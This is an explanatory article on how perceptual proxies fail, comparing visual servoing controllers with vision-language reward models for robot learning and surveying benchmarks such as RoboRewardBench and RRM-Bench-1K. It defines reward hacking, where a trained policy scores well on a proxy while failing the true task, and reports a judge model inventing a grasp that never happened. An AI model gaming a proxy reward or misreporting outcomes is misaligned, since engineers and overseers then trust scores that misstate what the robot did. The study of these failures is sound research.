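# Optimizing toward perceptual proxies in vision-language reward models: what visual servoing failures show

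## Image error, robot pose and task success

Visual servoing is the control of a robot's motion by feedback from camera images. A computer repeatedly measures the difference between the camera's current image and the target image, and the robot moves to reduce it. In *Performance Tests for Visual Servo Control Systems*, Gans, Hutchinson and Corke (2003) credit Shirai and Inoue with the first description, in 1973, of a feedback loop that used visual data to position a robot accurately. In *Visual Servoing*, Chaumette (2020) lists applications including grasping with a robot arm, aircraft landing, satellite rendezvous and biopsies with an ultrasound probe.

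Robots now also learn from images through learned visual rewards. A vision-language model (VLM), a neural network that takes images or video together with text, receives a task instruction and footage of a robot's attempt, and outputs a number for how well the attempt went. This number is the reward, and training adjusts the robot's behaviour to raise it. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *CriticHack* that learned visual rewards are increasingly replacing those that engineers design by hand.

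Both methods rely on a perceptual proxy, a quantity computed from appearance that stands in for task success. A robot can score well on the proxy and still fail at the task. Visual servoing scenes are often simple enough (a few points, one moving camera) for engineers to work out exactly how this happens.

### From the scene to a score

The state x of a scene at any moment includes the pose (position and orientation in three-dimensional space) of the camera, the gripper and every object, along with anything else that matters to the task, such as whether a cup is full. The camera C turns the state into an image y = C(x), and a function J turns the image into a score J(y). If the function takes a video, y is a sequence of images. A controller or a training process then changes what the robot does to improve the score. Servoing engineers usually use an error as the score, so lower is better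 and zero is perfect.

The score depends on the state only through the image, so two states that produce the same image get the same score for any choice of J, however much the states differ. Task success depends on the state itself, such as whether a peg is in its hole. In a simulator, a program can read the state directly and compute a ground-truth reward from it. On a physical robot, somebody usually has to check the state or rely on the images.

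### Centring a square

*Visual Servoing*, a handbook chapter by Chaumette, Hutchinson and Corke (2016), uses the example of a camera on the end of a robot arm. The task is to move the camera until a square is in the centre of its image. Software finds the square's four corners, and their horizontal and vertical image coordinates give eight numbers, the visual features s. The desired values of those numbers, s*, can be measured from a picture taken at the goal. The image error is the difference, e = s − s*.

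Every pass through the loop goes through the same steps: take an image, find the corners, compute the features, subtract the desired values, send the robot a new velocity. If the square looks too small, the camera should move closer. If the square looks tilted, the camera should roll. A single formula combines all such corrections:

v = −λ L⁺ e

Here v is the camera's velocity, with three components for movement and three for rotation, and λ is a positive constant that sets the speed of the correction. L⁺ comes from the interaction matrix, which relates the camera's velocity to how fast the image features change. The formula is designed to make every component of the error shrink at a rate proportional to its size, so that the corners move towards their target positions quickly at first and then more slowly. In practice the controller has to use an estimate of L⁺, because the matrix depends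 on how far away each corner is.

This is image-based visual servoing (IBVS), in which the error consists of quantities measured in the image. In pose-based visual servoing (PBVS), the software first estimates the camera's position and orientation relative to the square, using the positions of the corners, the known dimensions of the square and the camera's internal parameters, such as its focal length. The software might calculate that the camera is 40 centimetres too far back and 20 degrees off in roll, and the controller then reduces those errors. PBVS still fits the scheme of state, image and score because the pose estimate comes from the image, but its score is an estimate of the camera's physical pose error rather than a direct measurement of the image.

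The choice affects how the robot moves. Gans and colleagues explain that IBVS controls where the corners go in the image but does not directly control the camera's path through the room. PBVS does the reverse.

Whether the image error is a proxy depends on the robot's task. If the task is only to photograph a centred square, the error measures success directly. Usually the image matters because it indicates the camera's pose. When the camera is in the right place, the gripper is directly above a part and can pick it up. But the image error can be low even when the pose is wrong, and a robot in the right pose can still fail if the gripper closes too early and drops the part.

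### Policies, rewards and reward hacking

In the square example an engineer wrote the rule that turns images into motion. A robot can also learn such a rule, which then goes by the name of policy: the rule, usually a neural network, by which a robot chooses actions. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding a good policy by letting the robot act, scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is the reward. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, give the standard formal statement. The method looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

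r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. Many robotics projects simplify this and give one reward for a whole attempt, or episode. Either way the designer has an objective in mind and has to specify the reward so that the policy which maximises it also achieves the objective. The formula contains only the reward, so any gap between reward and objective passes straight into what the training process looks for.

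On real robots, the reward has traditionally come from people who label attempts one by one, or from hand-written formulas that take long trial and error to tune. Vision-language models are appealing because they could replace both, but the meaning of their scores varies from model to model. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes scores that people read as progress through the task, likelihood of success, or similarity to a goal.

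Designers choose a proxy because it seems to track what they want. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy reward as one that correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that some base policy visits. The correlation is therefore established only for that policy's behaviour, for example the robot's behaviour before training, and further training can change that behaviour.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines reward hacking as occurring when optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance according to the true reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly summarises the term as doing well by the proxy and badly by the true reward. Under both definitions, a robot can hack its reward without intending anything, as long as training favoured high-scoring behaviour and some of that behaviour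 was not what the designer wanted.

### Three questions about an image-based objective

In *What Tasks Can Be Performed with an Uncalibrated Stereo Vision System?*, Hespanha, Dodds and colleagues (1999) require the best score to imply the intended state. Any control by vision needs a measurable error that, if zero, indicates that the robot has accomplished the task. They write the task in the world as an equation T(f) = 0 about a set of points f in the workspace, and its encoding in the image as an equation E(y) = 0 about the cameras' measurements y of those points. The encoding verifies the task if E is zero exactly when T is zero, for every admissible arrangement of the points and for every camera model that might be the true one.

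Their simplest task is to bring two points together, such as a pin on a plug and the matching hole in a socket. One camera is not enough to verify this, because the pin can cover the hole in the image while still being ten centimetres in front of it. Two cameras with different viewpoints are enough if every point in the workspace gives a different pair of measurements. If the pin and hole then coincide in both images, they coincide in space, even if the cameras are not accurately calibrated. Other tasks, including some that involve actual distances, cannot be verified from image measurements in this way without good calibration. Whether an image-based error can verify success therefore depends on both the task and the cameras.

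The output of a neural network rarely has an exact zero that means "done", so for a learned reward the looser question is whether the executions that score near the top are successes. A false positive is a failed execution that the reward model scores as a success or near-success.

An objective can specify the goal correctly even though steps that improve the score don't lead there. Avoiding this failure corresponds to the other prerequisite that Hespanha and colleagues name, a control algorithm that uses the error to bring the robot to a configuration where the error is zero. A controller can stop short of the goal in a local minimum, where it computes no further motion although some error remains. It can also steadily reduce the error it measures while something else gets worse. Gans and Hutchinson (2003), in *An Asymptotically Stable Switched System Visual Controller for Eye in Hand Robots*,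 state that under IBVS the image error falls steadily while the pose error may rise or fall, and that under PBVS the roles are reversed. Control theorists distinguish local guarantees, under which the robot reaches the goal if it starts close enough, from global ones, under which it reaches the goal from any starting pose. According to Chaumette, guarantees for visual servoing are generally local, with exceptions for some well-designed schemes.

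In servoing, a step is a small motion of the camera, but in reinforcement learning it can also be a change to the policy, made after many attempts. The question is then whether a policy that scores somewhat better is any closer to doing the task. A reward for final success alone gives little guidance when the robot almost never succeeds. This is a large part of the motivation for progress rewards, which Zhang and colleagues describe as signals of whether the robot is advancing the task, changing nothing, or undoing earlier progress. But if the progress signal is wrong partway through the task, it misdirects training from the start.

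All of this assumes that the image still contains the needed evidence throughout the motion. In the square example, a corner that leaves the frame stops contributing to the error, and if too few corners remain, the software can no longer compute the pose. PBVS can meet the other two requirements and still fail this one. If its pose estimates are perfect, zero error means the right pose and the controller converges from any start, but Chaumette and colleagues point out that in some configurations, points leave the field of view during the motion.

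In manipulation, unlike with a motionless square, the evidence of success may lie in the past. If the instruction is to put a key in a box and close the lid, a picture of the closed box looks the same whether or not the key is inside. A model that receives the whole video can do better, but only if the hand did not block the view when the key went in. Zhang and colleagues make the general point that progress depends on earlier actions and completed subgoals, so it is a hidden property of the task's history that a single frame may not reveal. Scoring one frame at a time assumes that the current image is enough to judge progress.

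### How far the comparison reaches

Applying these questions to both servo controllers and learned rewards suggests mechanisms to look for. Whether one of those mechanisms explains a given failure of a learned reward is an empirical question, since a resemblance between two failures is weak evidence that they have the same cause.

That caution is justified for two reasons. First, a servo controller follows a fixed law with known geometry, so before the robot moves, an engineer can calculate how each corner will shift for each camera motion and derive where the controller will stall or go astray. No comparably simple formula connects a robot's movements with the output of a large vision-language model. Second, training selects a learned policy for scoring well, so the policy can end up exploiting an error in the score that a fixed law would never have reached.

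The tasks also differ. In the basic servoing problem, the target stays still and only the camera moves, so six numbers describe every possible change. A robot that opens drawers and stacks blocks changes the scene being scored. The servo controller also has an exact target, the eight desired coordinates, whereas a reward model usually has a sentence, which may leave much of the successful final state unspecified.

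Some systems fall in between, such as the servo for following a car in simulation that Lee, Levine and Abbeel (2017) describe in *Learning Visual Servoing with Deep Features and Fitted Q-Iteration*. It compared images using features from a neural network trained to classify objects, rather than corners, and at each step it chose the motion whose predicted features were closest to the desired ones. Reinforcement learning set the weight of each feature so that irrelevant objects in the scene would not affect the choice of motion. Learning thus adjusted the error measure inside a control law of fixed form, using a separate, task-specific cost to evaluate each move. In systems with a learned visual reward, the reward replaces that cost.

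## How a vision-language model scores a robot's behaviour

The practical way to find out what a learned visual reward credits is to examine its inputs, outputs and training targets. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) surveyed 114 methods in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* and found outputs that included scores for progress, success and similarity, preferences between attempts, and predictions of future reward.

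### Similarity between an image and a sentence

The simplest design needs no robot data at all. It uses a model of the CLIP type, which consists of two networks. One turns an image into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length. Training on captioned pictures pulls each image's embedding towards that of its own caption and pushes it away from those of other captions. To get a reward, the designer describes the goal in a sentence ("the drawer is open") and measures how closely the embedding u of the camera image points in the same direction as the embedding w of the sentence:

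r = (u · w) / (‖u‖ ‖w‖)

The numerator multiplies the two embeddings entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the product of their lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them, which ranges from −1 to 1 and equals 1 when they point the same way.

In 2023, VLM-RM applied this idea to single images with an existing model, RoboCLIP scored a robot's video by its similarity to a demonstration, and LIV trained its embeddings for the purpose. *Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) describes LIV's training as aligning images of solved tasks with texts about the goal, and objects that visual similarity is not always the same as progress.

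In the drawer example, the embedding summarises the whole picture, including the table, the lighting and the robot's arm, and captions rarely distinguish a drawer that is open by two centimetres from one that is open by ten. The score therefore reflects whether the picture is the kind that goes with the sentence, and r is not guaranteed to rise when the drawer opens another centimetre. The benchmark *RoboValue* (2026) includes a test of whether a model's scores rise in the right order over a video. LIV scored 13.65 on unfamiliar robots and 5.52 in unfamiliar environments, against 86.79 and 81.38 for Robometer, a 2026 model built quite differently.

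### A question about success

A VLM that generates text can score a robot's behaviour by answering a question. The designer gives it the images and the instruction, asks whether the robot completed the task, and converts "yes" to 1 and "no" to 0. SuccessVQA (2023) fine-tuned an existing model, Flamingo, to answer this question from video.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word before it produces one, and these probabilities can provide a finer score. TOPReward (2026) prompts an off-the-shelf model to judge whether the video completes the task and uses the logarithm of the probability of "true" as the reward. The reward works better within a video than between videos. When Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) compared different attempts in *ROBOMETER*, they had to leave out TOPReward's usual rescaling because it would have made most attempts end near the top score.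 They then measured how well TOPReward ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task, using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. TOPReward scored 0.13, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 means as many wrong pairs as right ones.

According to Liang, Lin and colleagues, a model fine-tuned on labelled successes and failures can reject only the kinds of failed ending that its negative examples cover. If every failure in the data leaves the cup on the floor, the model can separate the two classes by whether the floor is empty, and training does not require it to detect where the cup actually went.

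### Preferences between attempts

It is often easier to say which of two attempts is better than to put a number on either. RL-VLM-F (2024) shows a VLM two images and a description of the goal, and asks which image achieves the goal better. The reply is 0 for the first image, 1 for the second, or −1 if there is no discernible difference. A separate reward network then learns to give each single image a score r that reproduces these replies. The usual link between scores and replies is the Bradley–Terry model:

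P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The formula gives a 73% chance that the VLM picks A if A's score is higher by 1, and about 95% if it is higher by 3. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change them, and no particular score means the task is done.

The scores also depend on the judgement of the person or model that ordered the pairs. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues put RL-VLM-F's question to GPT-5 mini, a small general-purpose OpenAI model, using the last frames of pairs of robot videos. It picked the better attempt in 55.5% of pairs that differed in quality, and the attempt at the right task in 65.1% of pairs that differed in task. Their own model, which compares whole videos and was trained to make these comparisons, was right in 82.5% and 97.6% of them, respectively.

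A simulator can do the ordering instead. Krack and colleagues collected 770 simulated episodes across 24 manipulation tasks and ranked pairs of moments by the simulator's own reward, computed from the true positions of the objects. They then trained a small network to reproduce the ranking from two camera images and a sentence. This ranking is about as good as a training target can get, because it is based on the actual state of the scene. The network ordered more than 80% of pairs correctly when the true rewards differed moderately. Accuracy fell again for the largest differences, which the researchers attribute to pairs of moments that look alike but have very different rewards. For example, the network could not identify the exact frame in which an object slipped out of the gripper.

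### Progress scores

Progress scores measure how far along a task is. GVL (2024) uses no labels and instead prompts an existing VLM to estimate the percentage completed in each frame of a video. The frames are shuffled so that the model cannot simply increase its estimate with each frame. Robo-Dopamine compares a "before" and an "after" image and returns a signed step between −1 and 1. RynnValue (2026) predicts the number of seconds left until completion, so a slow robot scores worse than a fast one at the same point in the task. ProcVLM (2026) lists the remaining actions, then estimates progress from that list.

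Liang, Lin and colleagues compare how such designs score a robot that has to back away from an object to grip it better. A score based on resemblance to the goal can fall when the robot backs away. One trained on elapsed time can rise whether or not backing away helps, and one based on a written procedure can rise if the procedure includes that step.

#### RoboReward

RoboReward, which Lee and colleagues released in January 2026, gives one score to a whole attempt. The model receives the video, the task and a rubric, and returns a whole number from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means no change relevant to the goal; 2 means a small but insufficient change; 3 means good progress, but with a major requirement or several requirements unmet; 4 means a single minor requirement is unmet; and 5 means complete success. The prompt, which *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reproduces, instructs the model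 to judge only the final state and to ignore how long the robot took. Lee and colleagues chose five levels because simulated robots trained faster with learned progress scores than with a learned pass-or-fail score, and because people label attempts more consistently with five levels than on a continuous scale.

Failures were hard to find because large robot datasets consist mostly of demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot and the task succeeds. Lee and colleagues took demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment, a collection covering 22 types of robot, and gave each one a score of 5. They added RoboArena, a set of policy evaluations in which people had scored both successes and real failures. They then created more failures from the successful videos in two ways.

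Counterfactual relabelling keeps the video and changes the instruction. GPT-5 mini describes what happens in the video and plans a different kind of failure for each score from 1 to 4. A smaller language model writes an instruction for each plan, then GPT-5 mini checks the set and rejects it if the scores don't fit. A video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot on the stove scores 5 for its original instruction. It counts as a partial success if the new instruction is to put the pepper on the shelf, and scores 1 if the new instruction is to clean the pot.

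Clipping keeps the instruction but cuts the video at preset fractions of its length, so that it ends before the robot has finished. GPT-5 mini also checks these labels.

Lee and colleagues used the resulting 45,072 training examples to fine-tune the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba. They left the part that processes images unchanged, so training could alter how the model uses visual features but not which features it extracts.

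These methods determine what a high score means. In the demonstrations, a video scores 5 if it runs to the end of the demonstration and is paired with its own instruction. It scores lower if it stops too early or is paired with another video's instruction. Neither method can produce a video of a robot attempting the right task and narrowly failing. Those videos come only from RoboArena, which makes up about 16% of the training examples and uses a single type of robot.

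The smaller model's average error on Lee and colleagues' benchmark was 0.845 with the full training data, 1.075 without the clipped videos and 1.450 without any manufactured failures. On the RoboArena part of the benchmark, which contains real failures, the error stayed close to 0.80 in all three cases, so the manufactured failures made no visible difference there. Lee and colleagues conclude that RoboArena alone covers too little variety. That is plausible, but the failures in the rest of the benchmark were made by the same relabelling and clipping as those in the training data, so a model trained without such examples was bound to do badly on them.

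#### Robometer

Robometer, from March 2026, scores every frame. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained it on over a million videos from 21 types of robot, plus some of people. It starts from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and takes an instruction and either one or two videos, each reduced to eight frames. For every frame of the first video it outputs a progress score between 0 and 1 and a probability that the task is complete. Given two videos, it also outputs which one does the task better. Training minimises the sum of three errors:

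L = L_preference + L_progress + L_success

The progress target for frame t of a successful demonstration with T frames is

p_t = t / T

so the fourth of eight frames has a target of 0.5 and the last has a target of 1. Nobody has to measure anything in the scene, which is what makes a million videos affordable. It also means that the label is a clock reading. Suppose one person steers the gripper to a cup in four seconds and needs six more to put the cup on a shelf, while another fumbles for eight seconds and then needs two. The moment of grasping has a target of 0.4 in one video and 0.8 in the other, although the cup is in the same place. If a demonstrator pauses, the target goes on rising while nothing in the scene changes. By construction, a frame earns a high score for looking like a late frame of a demonstration of the same instruction.

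Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues knew about some of these problems. Operators often keep recording after the task is done, so the team watched ten videos from each data source, estimated when the task was complete (typically 80 to 95% of the way through), and set the target to 1 from that point on. This corrects when the target reaches 1, but not how fast it rises before then.

The other training signals pull the score away from the clock. The team built three types of video pair:

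- a better and a worse attempt at the same task, often a demonstration and a real failure
- a video of the requested task and a video of a different task, whose progress target is 0 in every frame
- a demonstration and a copy in which part of it runs backwards, with targets that fall as the video rewinds

Real failures generally enter training only through the comparisons, because nobody knows what their progress curve should be. The model learns that a failed attempt is worse than a successful one, but it gets no label for when the attempt went wrong. Rewinding demonstrations is meant to supply that label. But Liang, Lin and colleagues point out that a dropped object falls forwards in time, so it looks nothing like a demonstration in reverse.

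The comparisons improved Robometer's ranking of attempts on unfamiliar robots and scenes. Kendall's τ was 0.31 with progress targets alone, 0.54 with comparisons added, and 0.64 when the comparisons included real failures. The correlation between score and elapsed time on successful videos barely changed across the same three versions, at 0.93, 0.95 and 0.94. A model's scores can therefore track elapsed time closely on successful videos even when the model is poor at telling good attempts from bad ones.

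The model also receives only eight frames. In a 35-second video, evenly spaced frames are five seconds apart, so the model cannot detect anything that happens between two frames and leaves no trace in later ones.

When a model is trained on both scores and comparisons, the labels can contradict each other. One video may have a higher score than another and still lose the comparison. *TrustRoboReward* (August 2026) edits the scores until their order agrees with the comparisons.

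### Accuracy on RoboRewardBench

Lee and colleagues also built a benchmark, RoboRewardBench, from 2,831 episodes with human-checked labels. A model scores each episode from 1 to 5, and the benchmark reports the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the model's score and the label. If all five labels were equally common, a program that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2.

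In January 2026, RoboReward 8B had the lowest error of 22 models, at 0.665. GPT-5 mini was second at 0.691, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind had trained specifically for robotics, was eleventh at 0.906. Four models had errors above 1.2.

Each model's error varies widely from one subset of videos to another. RoboReward 8B had an error of 0.100 on one set of pick-and-place videos and 1.394 on videos of two arms unfolding a towel, filmed from the robot's own viewpoint. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 ranged from 0.300 to 2.070. On videos of a robot setting a table and making coffee, the top-ranked model overall had an error of 1.200, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, ninth overall, had 0.167. A model's overall average is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform on a particular robot. Robot, task, room and camera position all change together between subsets, so these figures can't be used to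 identify which of them causes the differences.

Two features of the benchmark affect the ranking. The overall figure weights 23 subsets equally, so the 1,000 RoboArena episodes count the same as a subset of 19. GPT-5 mini also approved the labels of the manufactured examples before a person saw them, which probably raises its score. On RoboArena, where the labels started from human scores, GPT-5 mini had an error of 0.862, slightly worse than the 0.847 of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, which had no reward training.

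The January ranking is out of date. *FLORA* (Leng, Man and colleagues, October 2026) reported an error of 0.400 for Flora-Rewarder, a 27-billion-parameter reward model from NVIDIA, and 0.554 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Mean absolute error | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.400 | Leng and colleagues, October 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.554 | Leng and colleagues, October 2026 |
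| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | Lee and colleagues, January 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.682 | Leng and colleagues, October 2026 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | Lee and colleagues, January 2026 |
| Robometer (variant trained only on RoboReward's data) | 0.75 | Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, March 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.780 | Leng and colleagues, October 2026 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | Lee and colleagues, January 2026 |
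| Claude Opus 5 | 0.882 | Leng and colleagues, October 2026 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | Lee and colleagues, January 2026 |

Small gaps between rows from different months mean little, because the teams used different prompts and numbers of frames. It is still odd that GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, did worse than GPT-5 mini. The different protocols might explain this, and so might GPT-5 mini's role in making the labels. Flora-Rewarder's lead over GPT-6 Astra is much larger, and Leng and colleagues trace it to partly completed tasks, where a judge has to tell a score of 2 from a 3 or a 4.

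### Elapsed time and the state of the task

RoboRewardBench tests only the score at the end. To test scores along the way, researchers have mostly used value-order correlation, which is the correlation between a model's scores and elapsed time on successful videos. Liang, Lin and colleagues show that this measure is flawed, because a program that ignores the video and outputs the elapsed time gets a perfect 1.000, higher than any of the real models.

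A harder test, RRM-Bench-1K, followed in November 2026. It has 1,117 videos of learned policies running on real robots, with labels showing which parts of the task are complete at each moment. When a robot drops something it had already put in place, the labelled progress goes down. The labels make it possible to check how often a model's score goes down too.

RoboReward 4B had a value-order correlation of 0.807 and caught 4% of the falls. It caught so few partly because it was not built for this use, and its five coarse levels cannot register small changes. Robometer, which was built to score every frame, had a correlation of 0.832 and caught 26%. GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, caught 24% when it saw the whole video in order and 36% when it saw two moments at a time, but about two thirds of the falls it reported in the second case were false. Some models caught more than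 half, with even more false alarms. On videos where the task stalled, went backwards or ended unfinished, nearly two thirds of the 27 systems usually gave scores that followed elapsed time more closely than the state of the task.

The same systems were much better at comparing finished attempts. GPT-6.1 Sol and Flora-Rewarder each gave its highest final score to the most complete attempt in at least three quarters of the tasks, while a random choice would have picked that attempt in fewer than half. A model can therefore be useful for picking the best of ten recorded attempts even if its scores are a poor guide from one second to the next.

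Model size doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, since larger versions of the same model scored much like smaller ones on RRM-Bench-1K. The training target may matter more. Flora-Rewarder learned its moment-by-moment scores from human labels of where a robot acted badly, rather than from elapsed time. On 40 episodes with two-armed robots that Leng and colleagues labelled themselves, it found 53% of the half-second steps that people had marked as failures, while none of the ten general-purpose models found more than 12%. Flora-Rewarder also marked about 11% of the normal steps as failures.

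## Singular configurations and motions the image does not register

A controller that works from an image can only correct errors that change the image. For a single point, a short calculation shows which camera motions change the image.

### The interaction matrix for one point

Measure positions from the camera's lens, with X to the right, Y downwards and Z straight ahead along the optical axis, the line through the centre of the picture. A point at (X, Y, Z) appears in the image at

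x = X/Z, y = Y/Z

Differentiating with respect to time, with a dot for a rate of change, gives

ẋ = (Ẋ − xŻ)/Z, ẏ = (Ẏ − yŻ)/Z

The point itself stays still, so it moves relative to the camera only because the camera moves. If the camera translates at (vx, vy, vz) and rotates about its three axes at (ωx, ωy, ωz), then

Ẋ = −vx − ωy Z + ωz Y
Ẏ = −vy − ωz X + ωx Z
Ż = −vz − ωx Y + ωy X

The minus signs in front of vx, vy and vz are there because the point shifts left relative to a camera that moves right. Substituting these three lines into the previous pair gives the result that Chaumette and colleagues derive:

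ẋ = −vx/Z + x vz/Z + xy ωx − (1 + x²) ωy + y ωz
ẏ = −vy/Z + y vz/Z + (1 + y²) ωx − xy ωy − x ωz

The twelve coefficients, arranged in two rows of six, form the point's interaction matrix L. For several points, these matrices are stacked vertically.

The control law from the square example now follows. The desired features are constant, so the image error changes at the same rate as the features, ė = Lv, where v again stands for all six velocity components. The intended decay is ė = −λe, and solving Lv = −λe for the velocity gives

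v = −λL⁺e

L⁺, the pseudo-inverse of L, gives the velocity that comes closest to producing the desired change. If several velocities come equally close, it gives the smallest.

Now take a point on the optical axis, 1 m away. Here x = y = 0 and Z = 1, and most of the terms vanish:

ẋ = −vx − ωy
ẏ = −vy + ωx

If the camera moves 1 cm to the right and turns 0.01 radian (about 0.6 degrees) to the left, the two contributions to x are −0.01 and +0.01, and the point stays where it is in the image. The forward velocity vz and the roll ωz don't appear, so the camera can move towards the point or roll about its optical axis and the point stays in the centre of the image.

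Away from the centre, forward motion registers, but weakly. For a point at x = 0.1, moving 1 cm forwards shifts x by only 0.001, while moving 1 cm sideways shifts it by 0.01.

### Too few features and true singularities

One point supplies two equations for six unknown velocities, which leaves four independent motions that don't move the point in the image. In the example these are moving forwards, rolling, sliding sideways while turning back, and moving up or down while tilting back. Four motions are free wherever the point is, because there are too few features. This may be harmless, since a camera that only has to keep a face centred doesn't need to control them. Many different velocities would correct an off-centre point, and the pseudo-inverse gives the smallest, which in this example slides and turns the camera in equal amounts (in metres and radians).

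Each point gives two equations, so three points give six equations for six unknowns, which is usually enough to determine the camera's motion. But at certain poses, called singular configurations, the six equations are not independent. The matrix loses rank, and some motion of the camera changes no feature to first order.

In an earlier chapter, Chaumette explains that, for three points, the matrix loses rank if the centre of the lens is anywhere on the circular cylinder through the three points, with its axis perpendicular to their plane. The matrix also loses rank if the points line up in the image. The same cylinder causes trouble in estimating a camera's pose from three points, and Zhang and Hu (2005) call it the "danger cylinder" in *A General Sufficient Condition of Four Positive Solutions of the P3P Problem*.

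The cause is easy to picture at one spot on the cylinder. Suppose three points A, B and C lie on a table, the camera is 50 cm directly above A, and the line through B and C passes 15 cm from A. If the camera swings by 0.01 radian around that line, as if on a hinge, B and C don't move relative to the camera because they lie on the hinge. A moves 1.5 mm, but straight along the camera's line of sight. With a focal length of 800 pixels, A shifts in the image by about a hundredth of a pixel, even though the lens has travelled about 5 mm. If the camera had slid 5 mm sideways instead, A would have shifted by 8 pixels.

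Extra features remove most but not always all of these poses. With four points, each set of three has its own cylinder, and the full matrix loses rank only when the camera is on all four cylinders at once. *Complete Singularity Analysis for the Perspective-Four-Point Problem* shows that if the points are not in one plane, two to six such camera positions remain for any camera orientation.

The choice of features matters as well as their number. Some controllers use six numbers that describe how a flat object's image has been stretched, sheared and shifted relative to the target image. Facing the object squarely is a natural goal pose, but according to Chaumette, the rank of the matrix for these features falls from six to four when the object is parallel to the image plane, and servoing becomes impossible near that pose.

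### Large velocities near a singularity

A camera is rarely exactly at a singular pose, but the control law already produces oversized corrections close to one. Suppose that near the cylinder, 1 cm of some motion shifts the features by a tenth of a pixel. To remove a one-pixel error in that direction, the control law commands a correction of 10 cm, even if the error is only measurement noise. Closer to the cylinder, 1 cm shifts the features by a hundredth of a pixel, and the correction grows to 1 m. Engineers describe this with the condition number, the largest response of the features to a motion of unit size divided by the smallest. It grows without limit as the camera approaches a singularity.

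In *Singularity Analysis for the Perspective-Four and Five-Line Problems*, García Fontán, Nayak and colleagues (2026) simulated a camera that used four straight lines as its features. The singular positions included two lines in space. They placed the target near one of these lines and started the camera from four positions around it, with perfect measurements and an exact interaction matrix. The camera travelled almost straight to the target from two of the starting positions.

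The third starting position was on the opposite side of the singular line. The camera approached the line and then veered along it, at commanded velocities about a hundred times higher than on a normal run, before eventually reaching the target. While it was veering, its distance from the target grew but the size of the image error stayed roughly constant, so the problem was not visible from the error alone. From the fourth position, slightly further from the singular line and closer to the target, the velocities were also very high, and the camera didn't approach steadily. The affected region therefore extends well beyond the singular line.

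Estimating the camera's pose first doesn't avoid the problem. In another simulation, García Fontán and colleagues moved the camera along a fixed path and estimated its position from the same four lines. The estimates were almost perfect far from any singularity, but near a singular point they were wrong by up to 10 cm, with only slight noise in the positions of the lines. The image barely changes when the camera moves along the singular direction, so any method has little information for estimating the camera's position in that direction.

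### Small changes and learned rewards

Nobody can write down an interaction matrix for a large neural network, but we can still ask how much a learned reward's score changes when something that matters to the task changes slightly.

A reward is a single number, so in any scene with several movable things, many small changes leave it the same. This is true even of good rewards. A reward for bringing a cup close to a saucer, for example, doesn't change while the cup circles the saucer at a constant distance. Counting equations therefore isn't enough to identify a bad reward. The problem arises when the reward doesn't change along a direction in which the robot has to move.

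Insertion tasks are a demanding test because tiny differences decide whether they succeed. *InsertAnything* (2026) explains that when a peg barely fits its hole, a slight sideways or twisting error can press it against the rim, where pushing down achieves little. The paper's reward uses measured distances and angles, and gives more credit for downward movement once the peg is aligned.

A CLIP-type reward has much coarser input. *Reward-Zero* (Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues, 2026) tested one on five simulated tasks, using frames from successful attempts at 0, 33, 66 and 100% completion. The score combined the image's similarity to a sentence about the goal with a penalty for similarity to the starting image. It rose noticeably in 13 of the 18 steps between consecutive frames, and in all six comparisons of the first and last frames. It varied widely when a drawer opened or a four-legged robot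 walked to a target, and much less when the robot inserted a peg or stacked a cube.

The researchers attribute this to resolution. Their version of CLIP shrinks the image to 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into 49 square patches. The peg is about 2 cm across and spans about 7 pixels, so it fits inside a single patch. Each pixel covers about 3 mm, which is more than the total clearance of a tight hole. The explanation is plausible, but the test included only one peg episode, with four frames, and didn't vary the resolution.

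Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues also had a small VLM describe each frame, then compared the description with the goal. In one prompt, they told the model to list only visibly completed actions, with "No actions completed" as a fallback. The model gave the fallback for every frame, so the reward never changed. With other prompts, it sometimes described a peg lying on the table as partially inserted.

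These weaknesses have been known since at least 2024, when *FuRL* described vision-language models (VLMs) as "fuzzy rewards" in its title. *MARVL* (2026) lists weak spatial grounding and insensitivity to progress among the main limitations of VLM rewards. According to *Beyond Pixels* (2026), nothing in the training of general VLMs makes their scores smooth or calibrated from one robot state to the next.

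### Contact and effect

Contact is a separate difficulty because touching a handle and almost touching it can look alike. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026) names hidden contact events as one reason similar images can correspond to different amounts of progress.

Lee and colleagues give three examples of scoring errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. In one video, the gripper missed the handle of a drawer and the drawer stayed shut, but the model gave the attempt 5 out of 5. When prompted to describe the video, the model generated a description in which the fingers closed around the handle and pulled. In another, a toy monkey was still in the air above the towel it was supposed to lie on, and the model again gave a 5. In the third, the robot opened the drawer, and the model gave it a 2. These examples were picked to illustrate failures, so they can't show how common such errors are. The drawer scores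 also don't fit the idea of a flat reward, since the failure scored higher than the success.

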